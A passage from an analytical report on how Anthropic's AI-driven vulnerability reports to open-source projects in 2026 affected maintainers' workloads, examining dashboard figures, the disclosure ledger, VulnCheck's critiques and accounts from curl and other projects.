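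Maintainers had also been receiving reports from people other than Anthropic all along. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" from researchers using language models, in a message that Walton (2026) quotes in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, by the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used projects, observes that anyone can now run a capable model on some code and forward the output. Apache had also received much better reports from Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds open-source security. Alpha-Omega had used one of Anthropic's Mythos models to scan two Apache projects, but Anthropic had not sent the reports itself.

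A maintainer who persuades Anthropic to slow down may notice little difference if most of the project's reports come from other sources. If a project receives ten reports a week and two come from Anthropic, halving Anthropic's rate leaves nine. If eight of the ten come from Anthropic, halving its rate leaves six.

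## What the public disclosure records show from May to November 2026

Anthropic started a public dashboard on 22 May, the day it disclosed the maintainers' requests, and gave a total of 1,596 reports. On 2 November it gave a total of 5,087, more than three times as many. Reports seem to have slowed sharply over the summer and then come much faster in the autumn.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
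| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reviewed reports sent | 467 | 1,862 |
| Direct reports sent | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports sent | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Reports patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

### Reports grew faster than patches

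The number of reports rose by 3,491, or about 21 a day, and the number of patches by 532, or about 3 a day. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number of unpatched reports tripled. Maintainers released about 15 patches for every 100 new reports, which was enough to raise the share from its low starting point but not to stop the backlog from growing. At these rates, the patched share would slowly approach 15 per cent and the number of unpatched reports would grow by 18 a day.

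Direct reports rose by 2,096, or about 13 a day, which was 60 per cent of the increase. Reviewed reports rose by 1,395, or between 8 and 9 a day. Because reviewed reports started from a much smaller base, they quadrupled, while direct reports nearly tripled.

Maintainers also acknowledged a smaller share of the reports, down from 91 per cent in May to 71 per cent in November. The number without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452. Some of those reports may have been too recent to have been answered, but a tenfold rise is what one would expect if maintainers had stopped keeping up. An acknowledgement is also a weak signal, since Anthropic counts any response. Even a reply that only asked for fewer reports would count.

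### A slow summer and a fast autumn

Judging whether Anthropic slowed down requires an estimate of its reporting rate before 22 May. Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, assumed in June that the first 1,596 reports had taken about 60 days, or 27 a day. His other June figures suggest a slightly higher rate. The ledger, Anthropic's public list of its findings, then had 1,611 entries, 27 of them marked as fixed. Garrity found ten unpublished bugs that were more than 90 days old and another 168 that would reach that age within a month. The remaining entries, about 1,400, must date from after about 10 April, and almost all of those had gone to maintainers by 22 May. That is about 33 reports a day in the six weeks before Anthropic's statement.

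*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), published on 8 September, gives a midpoint count of 2,298 ledger entries, of which 2,096 were reported without a confirmed fix and 202 were fixed. The data apparently came from Anthropic's 26 August update. On that basis, Anthropic had added about 700 reports in 96 days, or 7 a day. Counting every entry since withdrawn or marked as a duplicate would raise the rate to 10 a day, still about a third of the spring rate. Between 26 August and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 2,800 more, or 41 a day.

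Anthropic's reporting slowed around the time of the maintainers' requests, which fits with Anthropic having listened to them. But its models also produced fewer new candidates over the summer, about 33 a day compared with 174 a day afterwards, and maintainers did not have to read those. The whole programme seems to have slowed, which suggests a reason inside Anthropic at least as much as consideration for maintainers. Anthropic's August records may also have been incomplete, and some of the reports counted in the autumn may have gone out in the summer.

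Maintainers released a little over 3 patches a day in both the summer and the autumn, although reports arrived about six times as fast in the autumn. Patches lag behind reports, so some fixes for bugs reported in the autumn may not have been released by 2 November. Still, Anthropic was writing to many more projects by then, and one would expect more projects to produce more patches. The steady rate supports the idea that maintainers' time, rather than the supply of known bugs, determines how many get fixed.

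Direct reports probably account for most of the autumn surge in reports. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of them by 8 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), but at most about 2,550 reports of both kinds combined by late August. Unless the August count was badly out of date, it must have sent well over 2,000 direct reports in about six weeks. If the recipients had all asked for them, as Anthropic maintained at the time, it could still have slowed its reports to everyone else.

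The rate of reviewed reports changed less. If Garrity's 60-day figure is right, Anthropic was sending about 8 a day before 22 May and between 8 and 9 a day afterwards. It spread the later reports over more projects, so some maintainers could well have received fewer than before, but these totals show no sign of a lasting cut.

### Why totals cannot show one project's pace

The maintainers' requests concerned their own projects, so Anthropic could have granted every one of them while its total kept climbing. For example, if it cut one project from four reports a month to one and sent five reports each to ten new projects in the same month, the dashboard would show 47 more reports than the month before, even though the maintainer who asked for relief had received it. The total could also have fallen over the summer because Anthropic had finished with a few large projects, while it kept sending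 reports to an overloaded volunteer as often as before.

The average number of reports per project rose from 5.7 to 7.5, but a few projects that wanted hundreds could account for that rise. The published CVEs are concentrated. Of about 95 that Anthropic listed in November, 37 belonged to three projects: the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. Many other projects had one. These are only the bugs whose details have been made public, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the other reports were distributed.

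To check whether Anthropic paced its reports, an outsider would need to know how many it sent each project each week and, ideally, how many that project still had open. Anthropic reasonably withholds project names, because they would show attackers which projects have unpatched bugs. It could publish the figures without names, or the range across projects, but it has not.

### Confirmed vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not reported

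By 2 November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 vulnerabilities and Anthropic had sent 1,862 reviewed reports, a difference of 4,147, up from 1,259 in May. Anthropic still attributes the gap to "capacity limitations" but does not specify whose.

Anthropic's public explanations mostly concern the review of findings before they are reported. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" findings. *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service's own page, also attributes delays in sharing vulnerabilities to the time manual review takes. This explains why more than 31,000 candidates had not been reviewed, but not why thousands of bugs that had passed review were still waiting to be reported.

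Between May and November, reviewers confirmed 4,283 vulnerabilities, or 26 a day, but Anthropic sent fewer than 9 reviewed reports a day. Something after validation must have been holding many confirmed bugs back. If validation had been the only bottleneck, Anthropic would have reported each bug soon after review, and few would have remained unreported.

Many of the unreported bugs may never need a report, because the project already knows about them or is unlikely to fix them. Anthropic doesn't say how many, but even if half were in this group, about 2,000 others would remain. Writing a good report and checking for an existing fix also take time, so the limited capacity of Anthropic or its contractors may explain some of the delay. Anthropic may also have been waiting for maintainers to catch up. It says it considers their existing load, so it probably held back some reports deliberately,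 but the dashboard doesn't show how many.

Anthropic describes the ledger as covering findings that it has reported or plans to report, but in November only 193 entries were waiting to be sent. Either Anthropic did not plan to report most of the 4,147 unreported bugs, or it adds a bug to the ledger only shortly before writing to the maintainers. The second explanation seems more likely, since Anthropic says elsewhere that it has not "yet" reported these bugs.

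In June, Garrity estimated that the much larger backlog of candidates would take 2.4 years to clear. He divided all 23,019 candidates by the rate at which Anthropic had been sending reports, although Anthropic had already reported 1,596 of them. Excluding those gives 2.2 years. On 2 November, about 32,900 candidates remained unreported. Clearing them would take more than four years at the average rate since May, or a little over two at the autumn rate. These figures are not forecasts, because many candidates will turn out to be wrong, already known or not worth reporting. But Anthropic was finding candidates faster than it could report them, at about 91 a day against 21.

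### What the dashboard counts

The May dashboard counted only bugs found by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had started using for this work in February, while the November version covers every Claude model and goes back to November 2025. Some of the increase may be old reports that Anthropic had not counted before. For example, a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had described when it launched Project Glasswing was missing from the ledger in June but appears in the November list. The wider scope probably doesn't affect the comparison much. It was already in place by September, when the ledger had only about 700 more reports than in May, so it can hardly account for more than that.

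When Anthropic removed duplicates from its count of direct reports in November, its totals for all reports and for acknowledgements also fell. It stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn, too. VulnCheck found 1,654 entries marked as duplicates in the November ledger, which is close to the drop in direct reports from nearly 5,000 to 3,225. Most of the duplicates had therefore probably gone straight to maintainers.

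Removing duplicates makes sense for counting vulnerabilities but not for measuring workload, because a maintainer has to read the second report to learn that it describes the same bug as the first. If Anthropic had sent all 1,654 duplicates, maintainers would have received about 6,700 reports by November. The average since May would be 31 a day, about the same as the spring rate, instead of 21. This further weakens the case that reporting slowed overall.

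Anthropic counts a patch once maintainers have released it, whether or not they replied to the report, but the total of 629 may omit fixes released without an advisory. The 4,458 unpatched reports include some that are false and some that describe real bugs the maintainers have decided not to fix, so the figure is not a count of open vulnerabilities. Neither kind will ever be patched, so these reports will stay in the unpatched total unless Anthropic withdraws them.

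The "true positive rate", the share of reviewed candidates that the outside firms judged to be real bugs, rose from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent. It leaves out direct reports but includes known bugs and ones the maintainers won't fix, so a project could receive ten true positives and have no reason to write a patch. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

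Maintainers and reviewers also disagree about severity. In November the outside firms gave the same severity as Claude to 88 per cent of the reported bugs they had assessed. Garrity found that, among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The two comparisons use different sets of bugs. Anthropic decides whom to contact first partly by severity, so if the maintainers' ratings are right, a fair number of the reports they received as urgent could have waited.

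### The ledger and VulnCheck's 217 fixes

The ledger lets Anthropic commit to a finding without revealing it. For each finding, Anthropic writes out the details in a fixed format and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter would change the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can hash them again and check that they produce the same string.

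The ledger's hashes are good evidence that Anthropic did not rewrite a finding afterwards, but poor evidence about timing. The hashed details include when Claude discovered the bug but not when Anthropic reported it, and the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also updates the ledger in large batches, and made no updates between 22 May and late August. An outsider can be sure only that a finding existed by the time its hash first appeared.

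VulnCheck has analysed the ledger several times and drawn harsh conclusions. The company sells data about vulnerabilities and the attacks that use them, so it benefits from showing that it tracks the bugs Anthropic reports better than Anthropic does. Its figures are still useful because anyone can recount them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which Garrity wrote on 9 November, calls the results "a staggering failure", mainly because the ledger marks only 217 bugs as fixed.

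Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patched bugs, almost three times the ledger's 217. The two sources nearly agree on the total number of reports. According to the breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine, the ledger had 4,866 entries that Anthropic had reported without a recorded fix. Adding the 217 patched entries gives 5,083 reports, four fewer than on the dashboard. The sources therefore differ on which reports have patches, and the ledger must still list about 412 patched bugs as only reported.

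The dashboard most likely shows more patched bugs than the ledger because Anthropic marks a bug as fixed in the ledger only when it publishes the project's name and the details, generally some weeks after the patch. The dashboard can count the patch immediately because a total doesn't reveal those details. The gap appears in every version. In May the dashboard had 97 patched bugs and the ledger had 27, and in September they had 421 and 202. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation, and Garrity, who noticed the mismatch in September, suspected instead that the ledger had not been reviewed enough. His suspicion has some support, because he also found that Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70 entries when the main ledger had 82.

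VulnCheck's most striking comparison was that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded just 15 more fixes. If the 217 are only the published fixes, that comparison greatly undercounts the fixes. The dashboard shows 208 more patches over the same period, about fourteen times as many, though still very few beside 2,800 new reports.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates, which Anthropic defines as bugs that match another of its own findings. Garrity had warned in September that other people would find and fix bugs while Anthropic waited to report them, and he took the jump from 2 duplicates to 1,670 as proof. (His article also gives the number as 1,654, which is the figure that fits the rest of his breakdown.) When a project already knows about a bug, Anthropic marks it as withdrawn. The 419 withdrawn entries also include retracted findings and entries that Anthropic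 replaced after editing the details. Garrity has better evidence in a September figure, which shows that 18 of the published bugs had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so maintainers had to read those reports but had nothing to fix.

He also asks how the true positive rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals increased. This is possible because the rate covers only reviewed candidates and counts duplicates as real. But he is right that the rate is a poor measure of whether a report was worth a maintainer's time.

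VulnCheck's own search for CVEs credited to Anthropic found 442, nearly twice the 230 on the dashboard. Some may come from work outside the open-source programme. Others may be bugs that Anthropic failed to match to an identifier, and if so, it may be overlooking patches too. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442, and it points out that the 442 make up about 0.5 per cent of all CVEs published in 2026. But CVE counts are a poor measure of how much Anthropic has added to maintainers' work, because most of its reports had not led to a CVE.

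Some press coverage confused these numbers further. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 4,866 reported entries as almost 13 per cent of 5,276 relevant vulnerabilities, but they are 92 per cent of those and 13 per cent of all 37,966 candidates. It also describes the 5,276 as validated, when they are the ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, and most went to maintainers without independent review. The 217 fixes are 0.57 per cent of the candidates, not less than 0.5 per cent. Even the correct percentage means little, because maintainers had never seen most of the candidates and could not have fixed them.

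### Publications past the deadline

The first sign that Anthropic was not keeping to its publication dates came in June, when ten bugs were overdue for publication and another 168 soon would be. Garrity called July "the real test" of whether Anthropic would follow its policy. Anthropic did not update the ledger in July or August.

All 1,596 reports from the May dashboard were at least 90 days old by 20 August. By 26 August, Anthropic knew of 421 patches and had withdrawn or merged 247 findings. Even if all of these belonged to the May batch, more than 900 reports in that batch had passed 90 days without a known patch. The number overdue could be much smaller, because most of the May reports were direct and Anthropic may have decided that its deadline did not apply to them. Garrity's September breakdown does not separately count bugs that Anthropic published before they were patched, so it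 is unclear whether there were any.

Details of patched bugs were also late. With the usual wait of about 45 days after a patch, details of the 421 bugs patched by late August should have been public by about 10 October. On 2 November the ledger marked 217 bugs as fixed. If "fixed" means that the details were published, about 200 were overdue. The delay mainly affects users and researchers, who could learn from the details, since the patches were already out.

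The delays mostly helped maintainers, since an unenforced deadline gives them more time to design patches, although the reports keep coming. Maintainers could not rely on that time, however, because the policy in force promised only 14 extra days. Anthropic still states that it will aim to proceed to publication at the deadline if a maintainer doesn't respond.

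## What maintainers say about reports to their own projects

Anthropic's totals don't show what happened at individual projects, but a few maintainers have written about their own. Daniel Stenberg of curl has written by far the most, and curl is the only project whose year outsiders can follow almost week by week. Curl is unusual because it has a full-time lead developer, an experienced security team and code that many people had already searched for bugs.

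### curl before the Mythos Preview scan

curl began 2026 with too many false reports. It had paid rewards for vulnerability reports since April 2019, and during 2025 more and more people sent in AI-written ones without checking them. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of that year's reports were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

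curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but GitHub emailed the full text of each private report and gave the team no way to publish invalid ones. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without offering rewards.

The reports had mostly stopped in February. They resumed in March and were much better. By 22 April, Stenberg was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI-written reports became predominant. More of the others described ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, recorded seven reports in a week, one of them a vulnerability. He attributed many recent reports that weren't vulnerabilities to ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

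Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and the share that were real vulnerabilities had at least tripled. The team was wasting less of its time, but it had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, document and announce.

Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who were only guessing, but Stenberg attributed most of the improvement to better AI tools. In LinkedIn comments quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he pointed out that HackerOne had changed almost nothing and that countless other projects, many of them not on HackerOne, had seen the same shift. His argument is fairly convincing, since a change in curl's rewards can't explain better reports elsewhere.

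### The Mythos Preview scan in May

Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, whose Alpha-Omega programme contacted Stenberg. He signed a contract and waited for weeks but never got access. Someone who already had the model then scanned curl for him, and the team received the results on 6 May.

The scan covered 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) found the word "confirmed" amusing because only the model had confirmed them. Curl's security team spent "a number of hours" on the five and accepted one as a Low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities.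 Stenberg thought these were very nicely explained and saw barely any false positives among them.

He concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". But curl was a hard test because AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone. One scan of such a well-examined project is weak evidence about the model either way.

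Anthropic did better in September, when Luna Tong, an employee using OSS Scanner before its public launch, reported the serious memory error that curl fixed in October. It was curl's first High-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The May scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so it missed this one if it was already in the code. Tong's report included a reproducer packaged so that anyone could run it, and Stenberg called both "awesome".

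In May, Stenberg wanted more scans of curl. He ended his post about Mythos Preview by hoping that it and other models would scan repeatedly until they found nothing more. Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* describes his provocative tone as partly strategic, because he wanted more bug reports. He told the Swedish magazine that people would now want to prove him wrong by running even more AI on curl.

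Three days after Stenberg's post, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours. In *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, he noted that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier, and that they arrived on a national holiday. He did not connect the reports with his challenge, and they may be unrelated.

curl is therefore an unlikely source for one of the requests Anthropic mentioned on 22 May. Its lead developer was publicly asking for more from Anthropic's model that same month. The pressure he was under came almost entirely from other people.

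### More than one report a day

On 26 May Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that reports were coming in at four to five times the 2024 rate. He normally worked 50-hour weeks but was now working more than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He was also concerned for his teammates and thought he might soon have to cut back.

He said the team could not let the reports wait. The backlog would grow unless they dealt with reports about as fast as they arrived, and having a list of possible security problems that nobody had under control took "a mental toll". Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release, a record for curl, with about half the release cycle left. None of the vulnerabilities found in the last few years had been worse than Medium. The strain came from the number of reports and from not knowing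 which one might be serious.

By 12 June the count had risen from twelve to eighteen. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, also described a week-long review by an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, who was working with OpenAI. The review produced 22 claimed issues, more than four times as many as the Mythos Preview scan, and by 12 June the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

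Stenberg's slides for a talk on 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, put the work at "hours to days per issue". Better reports took longer, but once the team had confirmed a problem, the fix was usually quick. At curl the slow part was deciding what a report meant. This differs somewhat from Anthropic's account, in which the maintainers who asked it to slow down needed time to design patches. Other projects may differ from curl, especially if their bugs need larger changes, or Anthropic may have used "patches" loosely for all the work that follows a report.

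#### A month without reports

In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. The team closed its HackerOne form, ignored security email and delayed its next release by two weeks. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service, but everyone else had to wait until 3 August, even with an emergency.

As far as Stenberg could tell, only one person tried to bypass the pause, by writing to his private address. "I just ignored that email", he wrote. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed pending feature requests, improved the documentation, travelled, and remembered why they enjoyed the work. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while and expected to repeat it.

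The CVE organisation had warned curl that it must answer some critical reports within 72 hours, but no such reports came up. Other open issues piled up during the month, and the team later brought the number back to normal. Stenberg could not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but he would have been surprised if they had. Several other projects copied the idea.

The pause let the team control its workload without needing any reporter to agree, and it applied to all reporters, not only Anthropic. But it did not reduce the number of vulnerabilities still in the code. The release of 14 October fixed 22 of them.

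On 20 October Stenberg announced another change, requiring people to report anything of Low or Medium severity publicly on GitHub from the 26th. He wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained, overloaded and "brought to the brink". More than 90 per cent of submissions in the last few years had quickly turned out to be below High severity, so the change would end most of curl's private handling of reports.

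He hoped this would spread the work across more people, though he did not expect it to reduce the work per report. Outsiders could help assess a claim, check a fix or trace when a bug first appeared. Attackers would also have slightly longer to exploit each minor vulnerability, which he regretted but saw no way to avoid. The team had considered dismissing all Low-severity reports but decided against it because reporters can appeal, and somebody else would then issue the CVE.

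### The 45 findings in November

Max Dymond, another curl maintainer, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November, an automated email arrived with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". It also included 23 ordinary bugs. At the May rate of a little over one report a day, curl would have received 45 reports in about six weeks.

The team had asked for the scan, and Stenberg acknowledged that other people would probably have found and reported many of the same problems. But the service sent all its findings at once, and the size of the batch was itself a problem. Stenberg used a script and a lot of manual work to post the findings to GitHub over several days, to "soften the impact" on his colleagues.

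His final verdicts appeared on daniel.haxx.se on 18 November. The team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all Low. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last was "completely wrong": it recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. A project that applied the suggested patch without careful review would have made its users less safe. (An interim count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) had six confirmed, so the team must have downgraded at least one after that.)

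| Anthropic findings at curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview scan, 6 May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Luna Tong's report, 15 September | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OSS Scanner, 5 November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases in the November batch, or 91 per cent, which is close to the true positive rates on Anthropic's dashboard. By curl's definition, 11 per cent of the cases were vulnerabilities. The second figure matters more to a security team that has to treat every claimed vulnerability as urgent until it has checked the report.

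The 11 per cent was below curl's average for 2026, and the share of ordinary bugs, 80 per cent, was almost double the usual 43 per cent. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He cautioned that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as Low severity. Some of the 36 might have received a CVE a year earlier.

The scanner's severity ratings were not exaggerated. It rated 44 of the 45 as Low and one as Medium, which the team lowered by one step. The difficulty was in distinguishing minor vulnerabilities from bugs with no security importance. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them.

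Stenberg said the maintainers "worked fiercely" for days on the batch, but he did not say how many hours it took. At his 2025 estimate of one and a half to twelve hours per report, 45 reports would take roughly 70 to 540 hours. This range is only a rough guide, because he made the estimate when most reports were junk, and it covered reading reports but not fixing anything.

The team had dealt with all but eleven of the bugs by 18 November, less than two weeks after the email. It had not yet started on the 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg complained that the reports were too long, a fault he finds in nearly all AI-written ones, and wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Although curl had a paid lead developer and had volunteered for the service, one delivery was nearly enough to discourage it from continuing.

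### Reports to other projects

OpenSSL seems to have had a better experience. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation praised Anthropic's reports, and Help Net Security also quotes him calling the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling".

Arapov liked reports with working exploits, which is consistent with Stenberg's opinion of Tong's September report. Both men were pleased when a report proved a serious problem and showed them how to reproduce it. Stenberg's complaints were about a large batch of minor findings. News stories about a product launch tend to quote satisfied people, and Arapov did not say how many reports OpenSSL had received or how long they took.

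There was less evidence for the Linux kernel in the spring. In April, Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were seeing more and better reports. People from 27 projects said yes, including the kernel, Firefox, Git, Python, the network analyser Wireshark and wolfSSL. He called the poll quick and unscientific, and people who had seen no change had little reason to answer. The poll shows that the change reached well beyond curl, but it gives no numbers for any project.

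Maintainers of the C library glibc, the text editor Vim and the JavaScript system Node.js supported Stenberg on LinkedIn the same month. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, added the complaint that different people were reporting the same flaw several days in a row. He and others were gradually giving up embargoes, the periods of secrecy before publication, because somebody with a widely available tool could publish the same flaw the next day.

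Jeremy Stanley had raised the same possibility on oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software. His 28 April message, which opened the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, was mainly about secrecy. He reasoned that AI companies may train their models on what people type into them, so discussing a vulnerability with a chatbot could make it easier for others to find. He wondered whether shorter embargoes would help. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could rediscover a vulnerability found with AI, and to stop handling such reports in secret.

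Stanley also thought maintainers should not use AI to write patches or advisories for vulnerabilities that were still secret. Walton replied on 21 May, the day before Anthropic's statement, with a list of Anthropic's suggestions for defenders, which included having a model triage reports, remove duplicates, write reproducers and draft patches. Walton thought these were good ideas for projects with thorough tests. But they would require maintainers to give a model the information Stanley wanted to keep from it, and Walton did not address that objection.

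Tarreau was referring to flaws that people find with widely available tools, which did not include Mythos Preview, and Stanley wrote about researchers using language models in general, so neither was describing Anthropic's own reports. Some of those researchers may have used Anthropic's public models, but Stenberg says that reporters rarely mention which tool they used and that the curl team doesn't really care. The only detailed accounts of Anthropic's own reports come from maintainers of curl, OpenSSL and Mozilla, and none of them says that Anthropic sent mostly false findings.

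#### Paid staff and volunteers

Most of these accounts come from people who are paid for the work. Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, funded by support contracts. Arapov speaks for a company. Mozilla is the extreme case of a project with paid staff. According to Elektroniktidningen, it announced in April that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, 180 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities that month, compared with a monthly record of 31 in 2025.

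Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios in March that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. He said some projects were now getting hundreds at a time, and cited two to eight hours of a maintainer's "unbudgeted, unallocated time".

If one report takes that long, six would take 12 to 48 hours. Anthropic had sent each project about six reports on average by 22 May. Somebody with three hours a week for the work, like some members of curl's security team, would need four to sixteen weeks to handle them, with no time left for anything else. A volunteer could therefore have good reason to ask for a slower rate after a number of reports that would add very little to Mozilla's workload.

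Robinson was talking mostly about poor AI-written reports, which were then reaching the best-known projects first. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, told Axios two months before Anthropic's statement that he and others were "all just praying" not to be next.

#### Maintainers who have not written

Anthropic has published the most CVEs for wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice, but public accounts from their maintainers are very hard to find. Of the three projects, only wolfSSL appears on Stenberg's list. These maintainers could probably describe Anthropic's reports better than almost anyone, but it is not known whether they found the pace comfortable.

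Sending Anthropic a short private reply asking it to slow down is much easier than writing publicly about its vulnerability reports. Public writing takes spare time, and an existing audience helps. The maintainers under most strain are the least likely to have either. Some may also prefer not to criticise a company that is finding them real bugs for free, and nobody can responsibly discuss a report in detail until its fix is out.

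The maintainers who made the requests may have little in common with those who write blog posts. The public accounts make the requests plausible because they describe the kind of workload that would lead to one, but they don't show how many maintainers asked.

### What maintainers owe the people who report vulnerabilities

Nick Wellnhofer was the sole, unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a library that reads XML files. Apple, Google and Microsoft all built it into their products. In 2025, a year before Anthropic's statement, he announced that libxml2 would treat vulnerabilities like any other bug, according to OSnews. He would publish every report immediately and give none of them priority.

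Wellnhofer argued that coordinated disclosure mostly benefits large technology companies, while the maintainer does the work unpaid. In his view, libxml2 had never been good enough for browsers or operating systems, and the companies that used it there should have improved it, replaced it or paid somebody. He put a warning in the project's description: "It is foolish to use this software to process untrusted data."

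This is fair to Wellnhofer, who had promised nobody a secure product. It is harder on people who use libxml2 without knowing it. They never saw the warning and can't replace a library inside their phone, and publishing a report before a fix exists exposes them first. He might answer that the companies selling the phones are responsible, and those companies certainly have more money to fix it.

Filippo Valsorda reached a similar position by a different argument. He used to lead the security team for Go, Google's programming language, and now works for an organisation of professional maintainers. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, starts from the idea that a maintainer may accept or ignore any contribution. For years he taught new colleagues that vulnerability reports were the exception, because the reporter was offering rare knowledge and keeping it secret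 until users had a fix. In return, maintainers owed the reporter a prompt investigation and credit.

He thinks AI has removed both halves of that bargain. Maintainers can find the same bugs by running a model themselves, so the knowledge is no longer rare. Attackers can do the same, so secrecy protects users much less than it did. The ability to tell which findings are real is now scarce, and a stranger can't help much with that. Reading an inbox of reports has become about as productive as reading a model's raw output.

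This argument only partly fits Anthropic's reports, because most maintainers could not run Mythos Preview. Valsorda acknowledged in a footnote that "anyone" was an exaggeration, but he expected openly available models to catch up within one to three months. Anthropic's reviewed reports also include some of the checking that he says is scarce. He accepts that reports still deserve special treatment if they come from highly trusted sources or describe extremely severe problems. By his reasoning, a maintainer might answer Anthropic's reviewed reports promptly and treat its direct reports like anyone else's.

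Other developers replied to him online. William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week, agreed that many describe real defects with unclear effects on ordinary users. He now leans much further away from coordinated disclosure. One advantage he had noticed is that a maintainer can ban somebody who sends rubbish, because another person with a better AI setup will soon report the same vulnerability properly.

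Juho Forsén, who has reported many security problems in Go, wanted maintainers to build closer relationships with individual researchers instead. Valsorda agreed that this would have been worthwhile with Forsén but doubted that such relationships would prove useful often enough. When someone suggested that vulnerabilities will become hard to find again once software contains fewer of them, he replied that he was describing the present and had no idea what the profession would look like afterwards.

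Stenberg's October post, *ignore the slop*, states the opposing view most clearly, though he was answering critics of AI, not Valsorda (Stenberg, 2026). He rejects their advice to disregard anything that AI had helped to find. He says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and that most were accurate. In his view, pretending that a proven vulnerability did not exist would be a disservice to users, or even a betrayal. He accepts that no law forces an open-source project to fix anything, but says that curl has a reputation to protect and that some of its developers have sold support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases.

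Stenberg and Valsorda disagree less in practice. Both think the duty is to users, and that reporters matter only as a way of protecting those users. Stenberg's team closed its inbox for a month, which Valsorda had recently thought was going too far. By the time he wrote his post, Valsorda could no longer find an argument that answering reports was the best use of time. Stenberg will fix a vulnerability once he knows about it, but he is willing to go a while without hearing about new ones.

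Maintainers who feel bound to deal with every real vulnerability have to care how fast reports arrive, so they have an obvious reason to ask Anthropic to slow down. Someone with Wellnhofer's policy has much less reason to ask. Wellnhofer gives the reports he receives no priority and keeps none of them secret, so he can let thirty wait as easily as one.

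## What surveys and large studies show about maintainers' workload

Surveys and studies of bug reports cover many more maintainers, including volunteers, than the few who have written publicly. None of them was about Anthropic, but they give some idea of how common the difficulty Anthropic described was and how maintainers treat bugs found by AI.

### What maintainers found hardest in 2024

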